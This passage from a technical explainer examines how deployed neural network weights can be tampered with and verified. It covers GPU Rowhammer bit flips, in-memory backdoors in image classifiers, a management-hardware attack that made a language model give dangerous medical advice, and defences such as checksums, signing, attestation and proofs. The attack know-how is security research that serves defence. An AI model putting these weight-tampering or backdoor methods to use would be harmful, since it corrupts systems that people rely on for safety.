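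*Find the Lady* assumes that both networks have the same number of neurons, but an attacker can add neurons without changing the output. For example, the attacker can replace the braking network's first neuron with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 2. The score for (1, 1) is still 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Jiang and colleagues' recovery method, CANON, feeds test inputs to a network, looks for neurons whose responses are proportional to one another, and merges or removes the redundant ones. If an approved copy is available, CANON then checks whether the remaining weights match it, allowing for reordering and rescaling.

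In tests on four image classifiers, the recovered weights passed this comparison every time, and recovery usually took well under a minute. But all the tests used handwritten digits, and the comparison covered only the layers that carried a watermark. An investigator looking for sabotage would have to extend the comparison to the whole network.

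## Can a network be altered in memory after it has passed its check?

On a device with a graphics processor (GPU), the software usually reads the model file from storage, holds it briefly in main memory and copies the weights into the GPU's own memory. The GPU reads the weights from that memory for every calculation. A hash taken at start-up usually covers only the file in storage, while the network may run from the GPU's memory for hours in a car or for months on a server.

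Changing a weight in the GPU's memory leaves the file untouched, so hashing the file again still gives the approved value. Restarting the device loads a clean copy and destroys the evidence. An investigator who suspects such a change has to read the weights from the device before anyone switches it off.

### How much can one bit change?

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, five hold the exponent e, and ten hold the fraction m:

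value = (−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

For the weight 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead gives about 0.5005.

In the braking network, the first outgoing weight is 2, whose exponent is stored as 10000. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 00000, and with a fraction of 0 this encodes zero. The score becomes 0·h₁ − 1·h₂, which can never be positive, so flipping this one bit stops the car from ever braking.

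Storing weights as whole numbers limits the damage a single bit flip can do. In an 8-bit weight, one flip changes the value by at most 128 steps, so it can't turn 0.5 into 32,768. Several well-chosen flips can still ruin the network. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 68.9% to 0.1% with 13 flips.

### GPUHammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to write to the memory it damages, but it has to run on the same hardware. Researchers had studied the effect in ordinary computer memory for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

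Researchers found eight bit flips in the part of an Nvidia RTX A6000's memory that they tested, and tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. Either one reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to less than 0.1%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would achieve. The other two changed bits in the fraction and never lowered any classifier's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

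These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts for each combination of network and flip, with each attempt exposing a different, randomly chosen weight. For one of the two harmful flips, though, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy. The researchers could not cause comparable damage with 32-bit weights because the same flips did not reach the top exponent bit.

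The attack also depended on the attacker and victim sharing one card, the victim's software reusing freed memory predictably, and the card's error correction being off. The researchers found no bit flips on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server card with a different kind of memory.

### Why error correction can fail

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The A6000 appears to keep 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data, enough to repair one flip and detect two. A much simpler code with the same abilities stores a single bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

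- After one flip, 0001 is closest to 0000, and the decoder repairs it.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally close to both, so the decoder can only report an error.
- After three flips, 0111 is closest to 1111, so the decoder "repairs" the last bit and returns the wrong value.

GPUHammer's bit flips were isolated, and Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence. AMD's bulletin on its own graphics cards, also titled *GPUHammer*, gives similar advice and says that error correction will either fix or report such corruption. That is true for one or two flips, but three can go undetected.

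In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. Across four workstation cards, they counted 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips, both on the RTX A5000.

The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not offer the setting. In the four memory banks they attacked, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip. The card responded to the triple flip by flipping a fourth bit and reporting a corrected error, as the simple code would. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack beat error correction on all four cards, but the paper supports this only for the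 A6000.

Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. At about one error per hour, this is a serious denial of service. Programs could also keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before stopping.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer from an ordinary program. The method based on the triple flip worked even when the computer's IOMMU was on, which restricts the parts of main memory an attached device can access. The method based on detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes off as the default BIOS setting. Two other teams had announced similar takeovers in spring 2026, also with the IOMMU off and without error correction.

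An attacker who controls the computer threatens integrity more than a single flipped weight does. The attacker can rewrite any weight, and can also replace the software that checks the weights or the hash it compares them with.

Nvidia responded with a security notice on 21 August 2026. According to the summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, error correction alone is not a complete defence, and operators should combine it with IOMMU isolation. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. The attack code is due to become public on 15 November, according to The Next Web.

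The paper reports no flips on cards with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. It argues that the takeover would also work on server cards such as the A100 if someone produced triple flips there, because those cards use error correction of similar strength. This is an inference, and nobody has demonstrated triple flips on those cards.

### A backdoor that exists only in memory

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to put backdoors into two small image classifiers while they were running. A trigger patch covering about a tenth of the image made the altered networks choose the attacker's class about 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

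Much of this effect came from the trigger alone. On one memory module, it fooled the unaltered ResNet-20 in 62% of cases with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

The altered networks were also somewhat worse at their normal task. With 8-bit weights, ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. On 1,000 labelled test images, that would mean about 53 more errors, enough for an operator who tested the copy in memory to notice. Tools that look for backdoors usually load the model from disk, so they would examine an unaltered network.

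The attacker has to run a program on the same computer, know the network's weights and find out beforehand which bits of that particular memory module can flip. In the three modules that Roy and colleagues tested, between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory pages (4-kilobyte blocks) contained such bits. Unintended flips can make an attack fail if it ignores these differences between modules. When Roy and colleagues tried an earlier attack designed to flip one chosen bit, extra flips reduced a classifier's accuracy on one module from 93.3% to 52.5%, a drop that an operator would soon notice.

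### Changing weights through server management hardware

An attacker with direct access to memory can change a network's weights without disturbing any cells. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on an Nvidia computing platform that altered a language model's weights in memory, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. When asked about chest pain, the altered model told the user to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

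The attacker needs network access to either the baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing a server remotely, or the data processing unit, which handles networking and other tasks for the server. Certain security settings also have to be off. Under these conditions, the attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed the scenarios and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts found the work credible, and one called the attack essentially the same as other direct memory access attacks. CNN gave examples of altered answers but no success rate, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it produces a particular answer.

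Attackers have had ways to reach these components. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of management controllers and built nine working exploits. *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, describes getting past the start-up check on an Nvidia data processing unit and attacking the server's memory from there.

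Error-correcting memory does not help against this kind of change. The memory controller calculates check bits for everything it writes, so the attacker's weights have valid check bits too.

| Demonstration | Hardware altered | Effect | Hardware tested without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Accuracy loss in five image classifiers | A100, RTX 3080 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Crashes and takeover of the computer, with error correction on only for the A6000 | Cards with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 |
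| ROBBIN | Three DDR4 modules in a desktop computer | Backdoors in image classifiers | None |
| Eclypsium | An Nvidia computing platform | Dangerous answers from a language model | None reported |

None of these demonstrations used a car's computer or a medical scanner. The risk is most direct for a hospital or manufacturer that runs its network on a shared server. In a car, an attacker would first need to run a program on the same chip as the driving network, for example through an entertainment app that shares the chip.

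### Random faults and chosen ones

Memory bits also flip without an attacker, for instance when a particle of radiation strikes a cell. Engineers call these soft errors and count the resulting failures in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Li and colleagues report that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a limit of 10 FIT. For a million cars, each driven an hour a day, that would be about one failure every 100 days. Li and colleagues also cite a 2017 case study of a neural network chip in which soft errors alone caused a failure rate far above this limit.

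Error correction works well against such errors because they are usually isolated. ResNet-50's 32-bit weights take up 103 megabytes, or about 6.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. If two bits flip independently at random, the chance that they fall in the same block is about 1 in 6.4 million. Double errors are more common than this in practice because a single particle can disturb adjacent cells, but they are still rare compared with single errors.

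An attacker can concentrate the bit flips. Under attack, the A6000 had one uncorrectable error per hour, which is a billion FIT, or a hundred million times the limit. The comparison is loose because most of those errors caused a crash rather than a wrong answer.

### Checking the weights while the network runs

One low-overhead safeguard is to record the range of values each layer produces in testing and raise an alarm if a value later falls more than 10% outside it. A weight of 32,768 would almost certainly trigger the alarm. But when Li and colleagues injected faults into an 8-bit classifier, none of the resulting misclassifications involved a value above the normal maximum.

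A device can also recompute a checksum over the weights themselves. RADAR, a 2021 design, does this for groups of weights. In 8-bit form, the braking network's four first-layer weights are 42, 85, 127 and −42 steps, which add up to 212. If the top bit of 85 flips, that weight becomes −43 and the sum falls to 84, so the device detects the change.

Someone who also flips the top bit of −42 turns it into 86 and brings the sum back to 212. The car would then never brake, and the checksum would still match. To prevent this, the device can multiply each weight by a separate secret number before adding. With 7 and 11 for these two weights, the flips change the sum by −128·7 + 128·11 = 512 instead of canceling. An attacker who knows the secret numbers can still choose changes that cancel, so the device must store these numbers where the attacker cannot read them. A message authentication code over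 the weights gives stronger protection but takes more computation.

Group checksums take up little space. With groups of 512 weights, an 8-bit ResNet-50 needs 50,000 checksums. At two bytes each, they occupy 100 kilobytes, or 0.4% of the size of the weights. A mismatch also identifies the group that changed, so a device could reload only that group.

*DeepDyve* checks answers instead of weights. A much smaller network processes every input alongside the main one, and if their answers differ, the main network processes the input again. The extra computation is the small network's own cost plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

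| Size of the small network | Inputs on which it agrees | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1% + 20% = 21% |
| 5% | 92% | 5% + 8% = 13% |
| 10% | 94% | 10% + 6% = 16% |

In the paper's illustration, the smallest checker adds the most overhead because it raises so many false alarms. Li and colleagues also weight errors by their consequences, since reading a stop sign as a yield sign is more dangerous than the reverse. On four image collections, their method removed up to 90% of the risk with about 10% more computation.

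DeepDyve relies on a fault not recurring when the main network repeats the calculation. This is reasonable for a temporary processor fault, but a flipped bit in a stored weight stays flipped until the weight is reloaded. The second calculation then gives the same wrong answer, and DeepDyve accepts it even if it still differs from the small network's answer. To protect against altered weights, a designer would have to reload them before the second calculation, or at least raise an alarm when the two networks' answers differ again.

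### Keeping attackers away from the memory

Error correction is still worth using, because it stops isolated flips and slows attacks. On the A6000, *GPUHammer* reports that turning it on slowed machine learning tasks by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. The check bits take up about 6% of the memory. Operators may have to turn error correction on themselves, as it was off by default on the systems the paper describes.

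A sudden rise in the number of corrected errors may also be a sign that someone is attacking the memory. However, *GPUThor* reports that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. An operator therefore has to watch how fast the count rises, and cannot take a stable count as a sign of safety.

Isolation removes the access that these attacks need. Some Nvidia server cards can divide their memory between customers so that no two share a memory bank, which prevents one customer from flipping another's bits in the way GPUHammer did. Each customer can also be given a whole card, though this leaves some hardware idle. Neither measure helps if the attacker's program runs in the same share or card as the network, so a manufacturer also has to control which software runs there. Keeping memory access protections on and restricting access to the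 management network are the corresponding measures against Eclypsium's attack.

Roy and colleagues propose a software defence for computers whose memory cannot be replaced, which is to find the pages that contain vulnerable bits and never store weights there. On one module, this returned the backdoor's success rate to what the trigger achieved alone. It would make 7.1% of the memory on their best module unavailable for weights, but 60.9% on their worst. Excluding only the most vulnerable pages would leave more memory available. The defence also depends on a complete list of vulnerable bits. An operator who had tested an A6000 with GPUHammer's method would have found 16 flips per gigabyte and missed nearly all the flips that GPUThor later produced.

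Better protection requires new hardware. *GPUThor* suggests error correction that can handle several bit flips, memory that counts how often a program activates each row, and integrity checks built into the memory system. SILK, mentioned earlier, is an integrity check of this kind.

### How long can an altered network run between checks?

Suppose a device reads every weight in the memory it is using once every T seconds and compares them with the approved version. If a check fails, the device needs R seconds to stop using the network's answers. Provided the check can detect the change, an altered network can run for at most

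T + R

seconds. Random faults run for T/2 + R on average, because they strike halfway between two checks on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can strike just after a check and use the whole interval.

The table shows what an altered network could do in a car travelling at 100 km/h with a camera that takes 30 images per second, if R is negligible.

| Time between checks | Images processed | Distance travelled |
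|---|---|---|
| One image (1/30 second) | 1 | 0.9 m |
| 1 second | 30 | 28 m |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 1.7 km |
| 1 hour (start of each trip) | 108,000 | 100 km |

Checking once a minute would limit how long a random fault can persist, but it would do little to protect a pedestrian in front of the car. For braking, the interval between checks, T, has to be short compared with the time in which a wrong decision becomes irreversible, or another system has to provide protection between checks.

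Small networks can be rechecked at short intervals without using much memory bandwidth. If a chip can read 50 gigabytes per second, reading ResNet-50's 103 megabytes takes about 2 milliseconds, so one check per second uses 0.2% of the bandwidth. Computing the hash takes additional time, which fast hashing on the GPU can reduce. Checking a 50-gigabyte language model once per second would use all of the same chip's bandwidth.

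A device can spread the work by checking a tenth of the weights each second. If it goes through the tenths in a fixed order, it reads every weight once in 10 seconds, so a detectable change lasts at most 10 seconds plus R. If it picks a tenth at random each time, a change to one weight lasts 9.5 seconds on average and occasionally much longer. Reshuffling the order each round keeps the schedule hard to predict and still limits how long a change can last to about 20 seconds.

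An eye clinic can leave more time between checks than a car can because its decisions can wait. If the clinic checks the weights every evening and releases results only if the check passes, it can repeat the day's analyses after a failure, before a patient acts on a wrong result.

A check can detect an alteration only if the alteration is still in memory when the check runs. Someone with the kind of memory access that Eclypsium demonstrated could change the weights, wait for the wrong answer and then restore them. If an instantaneous check runs at one unpredictable moment in each minute, a change that lasts one second has only about a 1 in 60 chance of being in memory at that moment.

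## What do signatures and hardware attestation prove?

A device that rechecks its weights needs a reference to compare them with, and it must be able to verify that the reference came from the manufacturer. A digital signature makes this possible because only the holder of the private key could have produced it. A hospital or regulator elsewhere also needs evidence from the hardware that the device is running the weights it checked.

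### From weights to signed bytes

A signature covers the bytes that encode a network's weights, not their numerical values. The braking network's first outgoing weight is 2, which a 16-bit floating-point format stores as two bytes with the values 64 and 0. Some programs store the 64 first and others the 0, so the same weights can give two different hashes. The manufacturer therefore has to fix the byte order, the number format and the order of the arrays, or sign the files exactly as they will ship. Signing the files is simpler, but then even editing a comment in them invalidates the signature.

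The signed package should contain the weights, graph, preprocessing code and settings, and it has to mark where each part ends. If a signer joins the parts without these marks, the weights 1 and 2 followed by the setting 3 give the same bytes as the weight 1 followed by the settings 2 and 3. The package should also name the product and the version. Otherwise someone could install a lorry's network in a car, and the signature would still be valid.

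A single hash of the package is enough if the device always checks everything at once. To check parts separately, the manufacturer can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the preprocessing, graph, weights and settings. The signer hashes them in pairs:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The manufacturer signs only the root. To check the weights alone, the device hashes them to get c, combines c with stored copies of d and H(a, b), and compares the outcome with the signed root. The comparison fails if someone has tampered with the weights or the stored copies.

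Large arrays can have their own hash trees. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that hashes networks on graphics processors, uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default. ResNet-50's 103 megabytes would fill about 12,600 such blocks, and the tree above them would have 14 levels. A device could then check any block using 14 stored hashes (448 bytes). This suits a device that rechecks its memory one part at a time, because it can check every part against the same signature.

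Gan and Ghodsi also offer a lattice hash, which adds up the blocks' hashes instead of combining them in pairs. If one block changes, the signer subtracts its old hash and adds the new one. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, they hash each block together with its position. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two blocks of weights without changing the sum.

### Loading the network and refusing old versions

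At start-up, the device should read the package into memory, hash that copy, verify the signature and run the network from the same copy. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to run it, an attacker can replace the file between the two reads. The device should also verify the package before interpreting it. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some model file formats to run their own code, and a program that opens such a file first may never reach the check.

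Old versions are a problem because their signatures stay valid. Suppose version 7 of the braking network misses some pedestrians and version 8 corrects this. If someone copies version 7 back into the car, it passes the signature check because it is genuine and unaltered, but it still misses those pedestrians. To prevent such a rollback, the device stores the highest version number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. It has to store this number in a hardware counter that can only increase, since an attacker who can rewrite the model file could probably rewrite an ordinary settings file too.

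The device should raise the counter only after the new version has started successfully, or a failed update could leave it with no network it is allowed to run. If version 8 turns out to be worse than version 7, the manufacturer has to sign the old weights again as version 9. An attacker can also block updates so that the car never receives version 8. The counter doesn't help against that, but an expiry date in the signed package can, if the car has a trustworthy clock and a safe way to respond when the date passes.

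### The OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned most of these steps into a standard format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and a signature over the whole manifest. The bundle can include weights, configuration files and datasets, so nobody can combine old weights with new settings unnoticed. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest and signature share one file, which users store alongside the model.

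Signers can use a company certificate, a bare key or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. For keyless signing, the signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records it in a public log. The person verifying the model has to specify which identity they expect.

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also reports integrating the specification into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, but describes that work as an experiment with a prototype. NVIDIA does not report how many customers verify the signatures, which offer no protection unless they are verified.

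NVIDIA's worked example of signature verification uses a pruned network for dashboard cameras. The user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs an open-source tool that checks them against each other. All three come from NVIDIA's servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could supply a matching set of forgeries. For this reason, a car should have the manufacturer's key built in at the factory.

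The verification command doesn't require a minimum version either, and NVIDIA lists the version number only as an example of optional metadata. A manufacturer who adopts the format has to add rollback protection. One way is to put the version number in a configuration file in the bundle, where the signature covers it, and have the device compare that number with its counter.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

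Large networks take a long time to hash. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. An operator who wants to check a network at every start may be tempted to skip the check because of this delay.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose hashing the weights on the same GPU that runs the network. They trust the processor's security hardware, the GPU's computing units and the certificate authorities, but not the operating system, the storage, the network connection or the companies that convert models. Their main concern is an attacker who changes the weights after the CPU has checked them but before the GPU uses them.

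In the paper's design, the GPU builds a hash tree over layers, components and the whole network. After fine-tuning, it can reuse the results for unchanged layers and hash only the rest. Hashing on the GPU narrows the gap between check and use, but the paper goes too far in claiming to eliminate it. If a network is too big for the GPU's memory, the GPU loads a piece, hashes it, deletes it and loads the next, so the copy it later runs is not the copy it hashed. The paper's example code has the same weakness, because it hashes the model file and then reads the file from disk again to load it. Unless the user supplies keys, the code also marks the network as verified without comparing the hash with anything.

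The paper claims that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is possible only for weights already on the GPU. By the paper's own figures, the fastest GPUs read about 3 terabytes per second, so reading a gigabyte takes a third of a millisecond. The connection from main memory carries 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring a gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds. The paper's CPU estimates are also inconsistent. It gives several minutes for a 100-gigabyte network but 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 networks of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

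Gan and Ghodsi provide better evidence on speed. They tested six networks on an RTX A6000, and their fastest tree design was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs accelerate with special instructions, their designs were 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the CPU. Their threat model covers only tampering that happens before the weights reach the GPU.

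Both systems also need the check to run on a machine that hasn't been compromised. Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge that hardware attestation depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which brings GPUs inside the processor's protected area and which their table lists as a future capability. Without attestation, someone who controls the operating system can report success without computing the hash.

### What a valid signature leaves open

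The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) gives "model X has been generated with this digest" as a typical integrity claim. The claim doesn't cover how well the model works, so verifying it won't reveal a backdoor trained in before signing either.

The signature also doesn't show who used the key. It could have been a thief or an employee with access to the signing system. Kaggle's prototype signs models automatically during upload, so someone who takes over an author's account could probably obtain a valid signature for a sabotaged model. A manufacturer that monitors a public log of signatures can later find ones it never made, but cars that are offline or don't check the log will still accept those signatures.

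Maruseac and colleagues describe a signing tool that verifies files. They write that signing gives users confidence in the models they are "running", but a workshop could verify the approved file in front of an inspector while the car runs a different one.

### Secure boot and trusted execution environments

Secure boot extends the signature check to the software that does the checking. The chip contains a small program that nobody can rewrite, along with the manufacturer's public key or a hash of that key. This program verifies the next program before starting it, that program verifies the operating system, and the operating system verifies the software that loads the network. The device does not start any program whose signature is invalid.

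A flaw in any link undermines everything after it. Lyakhov's attack, mentioned earlier, bypassed such a start-up check on an Nvidia data processing unit. A distant hospital also learns nothing from secure boot, because the device makes all the decisions itself.

A device can produce evidence for others by recording what it starts. A special register in the hardware begins at zero. Before each program starts, the one before it hashes it and updates the register:

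new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

No software can set the register to a value of its choice. Once an altered start-up program has been recorded, it cannot remove itself from the record, because the hash function makes it infeasible to find later entries that would return the register to the approved value. Starting the same programs in a different order also gives a different value.

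On a shared server, the hospital also has to worry about the server's owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures (hashes) its initial software when it starts.

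*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes an attestation method for GPUs that uses only software, because hardware support was still limited. Later Nvidia server GPUs have their own protected mode and can sign statements about their state.

### Following one attestation

Suppose a hospital rents a server to analyse eye scans and wants to send images only if the approved network will process them.

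1. The hospital sends the server a random number it has never used before.
2. The processor has already measured the software in the protected virtual machine. That software now loads the network, hashes it and adds the hash to a register.
3. The protected software creates a key pair for an encrypted connection. The processor signs a statement containing the measurements, the hospital's random number and a hash of the new public key.
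4. The hospital checks that the signing key has a certificate from the chip maker, that the random number is its own and that the processor's firmware has no known flaw.
5. It compares the measurements with the approved values. If they all match, it sends the images over the encrypted connection. If any differ, it sends nothing.

The random number prevents the server from replaying last month's statement. The connection key protects against a relay, because a dishonest server could forward a genuine statement from an honest one but couldn't decrypt the images.

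The processor measures only the first software to start, and that software adds the network's hash to the statement. The hospital must therefore approve the loading software as well as the network. If the network runs on a GPU, the hospital also needs a statement from the GPU, or the weights leave the protected area on their way to it.

An attestation statement records what the software loaded and when. It stays valid even if a bit flips in the GPU's memory a minute later. The hospital can ask for a new statement, but this reveals the change only if the protected software hashes the weights in memory again instead of repeating the old hash.

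### TEE.fail

Hardware attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted these keys from up-to-date servers.

The attackers place a small circuit board between a DDR5 memory module and its socket and record the encrypted data passing through, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also need control of the server's operating system. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled bytes, so the attackers can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They could work out the private key by watching a signature being calculated.

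The researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel machines and could then sign false statements that passed verification. In the hospital's procedure, step 4 would succeed and step 5 would compare measurements that the attacker had invented. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware, even with a newer AMD safeguard against this kind of observation turned on. They used the forged statements to undermine Nvidia's protected GPU mode as well, so that a job could run unprotected while its owner received an attestation that it was protected.

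Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside what their products promise to prevent, and AMD planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. These replies are consistent with the companies' documentation, but the hospital still has to rely on the cloud provider's guards and staff, which attestation was supposed to make less necessary.

A car's exposure differs from a server's because its owner and every workshop have physical access to it. TEE.fail describes attacks on servers with plug-in memory modules. Many car computers have memory soldered to the board, which is harder to tap, and the paper does not show whether the same method would work on them. A manufacturer can limit the damage by giving each car its own key, so that an attacker who steals one can impersonate only that car.

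### Proving that an output came from a committed network

A mathematical proof can replace trust in the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For an input x, the provider returns the output y with a proof that the committed network turns x into y. This works even if the machine running the network is untrustworthy, as long as the commitment matches the approved version.

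Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a server runs the braking network's first layer on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). The sums inside the neurons are 3 and 2 for the first input and 1 and 3 for the second. Instead of recalculating both, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and mixes the inputs:

5·(1, 1) + 7·(1, 0) = (12, 5)

The layer turns (12, 5) into 12 + 2·5 = 22 and 3·12 − 5 = 31. Mixing the server's answers with the same random numbers, 5 and 7, gives 5·3 + 7·1 = 22 and 5·2 + 7·3 = 31, so the answers pass. If the server had lowered the weight 3 to 2, the second neuron's answers would be 1 and 2, and their mixture would be 19 instead of 31. With a thousand inputs, the verifier would still run the layer only once. A wrong answer passes only if its errors cancel, which is very unlikely when the random numbers come from a large range.

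SafetyNets, published in 2017 by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, applied a more elaborate protocol of this kind to whole networks. The protocol could handle only additions and multiplications, so the designers replaced functions such as ReLU with squaring. Their networks had three or four layers, and one reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. To use the method, a manufacturer would have had to retrain the braking network without ReLU and approve it again.

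Later systems can handle ReLU and keep the weights secret, but they are slow. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 27,000 images in 15 minutes. Driving networks are much smaller, but a car still can't wait for a proof before it brakes. After an accident, an investigator could ask for a proof of one logged decision.

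These systems usually calculate with whole numbers instead of the GPU's floating-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different version of the network. The manufacturer has to approve that version or show that the rounding never changes a decision that matters. The proof also takes the input x as given, so it doesn't show that x is what the camera recorded.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that takes less computation than a cryptographic proof. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the values a language model computes internally, and the verifier compares it with its own calculation. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences between GPUs. In the paper's tests, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The tests don't rule out an attacker designing a change that preserves the fingerprint.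 The verifier also needs access to the model's weights.

### Certifying an update

The methods described so far compare a network with one approved version. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider a company that adapts an approved network and wants to keep the new weights secret. A regulator wants to know that the company changed the network only in an agreed way. The original provider publishes a commitment to the old weights, W₀. The company publishes a commitment to the new weights, W*, and a proof about the difference Δ = W* − W₀.

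The regulator can set one of these kinds of limit for each block of weights. The last two columns are for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

| Limit on Δ | What the proof tests | Proof size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm: the square root of the sum of squared changes is at most ε | 40 sums of the changes with random signs | 67 KB | 19 s |
| Rank: Δ is the sum of at most r tables, each the product of one column and one row | Whether two polynomials agree at a random point | 2.2 KB | 29 s |
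| Sparsity: at most k weights differ | Sums of the changes with random multipliers | 15 KB | 49 s |

The rank limit suits LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds low-rank updates. Shang and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The complete proof was 1.7 megabytes and took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. When they lowered the limit to rank 4, the verifier rejected every attention layer. A general-purpose proof system needed about 11 hours for the norm of a single large block.

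The rank and sparsity tests each rejected all 500 violations. For the norm test, the researchers exceeded the limit by 50% and report 498 rejections in 500 trials. This result does not follow from their published formula, which puts the threshold for each sum at 4.4·ε with their settings. A random-sign sum of many small changes follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the norm, here 1.5·ε. Such a sum exceeds the threshold about once in 300 attempts, so forty sums should catch the violation in only about 13% of trials.

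Unless the prototype used a stricter threshold, which it may have, the test becomes reliable only when the norm is nearly three times the limit. The paper's proof sketch for this part also treats an upper bound on the probability of a large sum as a lower bound. A regulator should not rely on the norm certificate until somebody resolves this. The prototype also simulates some of its cryptography, so a finished product's times could be quite different.

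### Can a permitted change be harmful?

Each kind of limit permits a change that makes the braking network dangerous. A sparsity limit of one weight permits the sign change described earlier, after which the car never brakes. Large networks are not much safer, since Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50 by changing the signs of two weights. Shang and colleagues allowed 200 changes in one block of GPT-2.

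A rank limit of 1 is enough to make a layer blind to something. Let W be the layer's weights and u a list of numbers of length 1 that describes a pattern in the layer's inputs. The update

Δ = −(W·u)·uᵀ

is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank 1. The new layer's response to the pattern is W·u − W·u = 0. In the braking network, let u be (0, 1), the second sensor. The incoming weights change from (1, 2) and (3, −1) to (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the score becomes 2·x₁ − 3·x₁ = −x₁. The car again never brakes for non-negative readings, and a rank-1 certificate would be valid.

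The norm of a change is a poor measure of its harm. The fine-tuning step described earlier had a norm of only 0.2, but it raised the braking threshold from 0.2 to about 0.35 times x₁. Swapping the two hidden neurons has a norm of 6.6 but does not affect the car's behaviour. Any norm limit between these values accepts the harmful change and rejects the harmless one.

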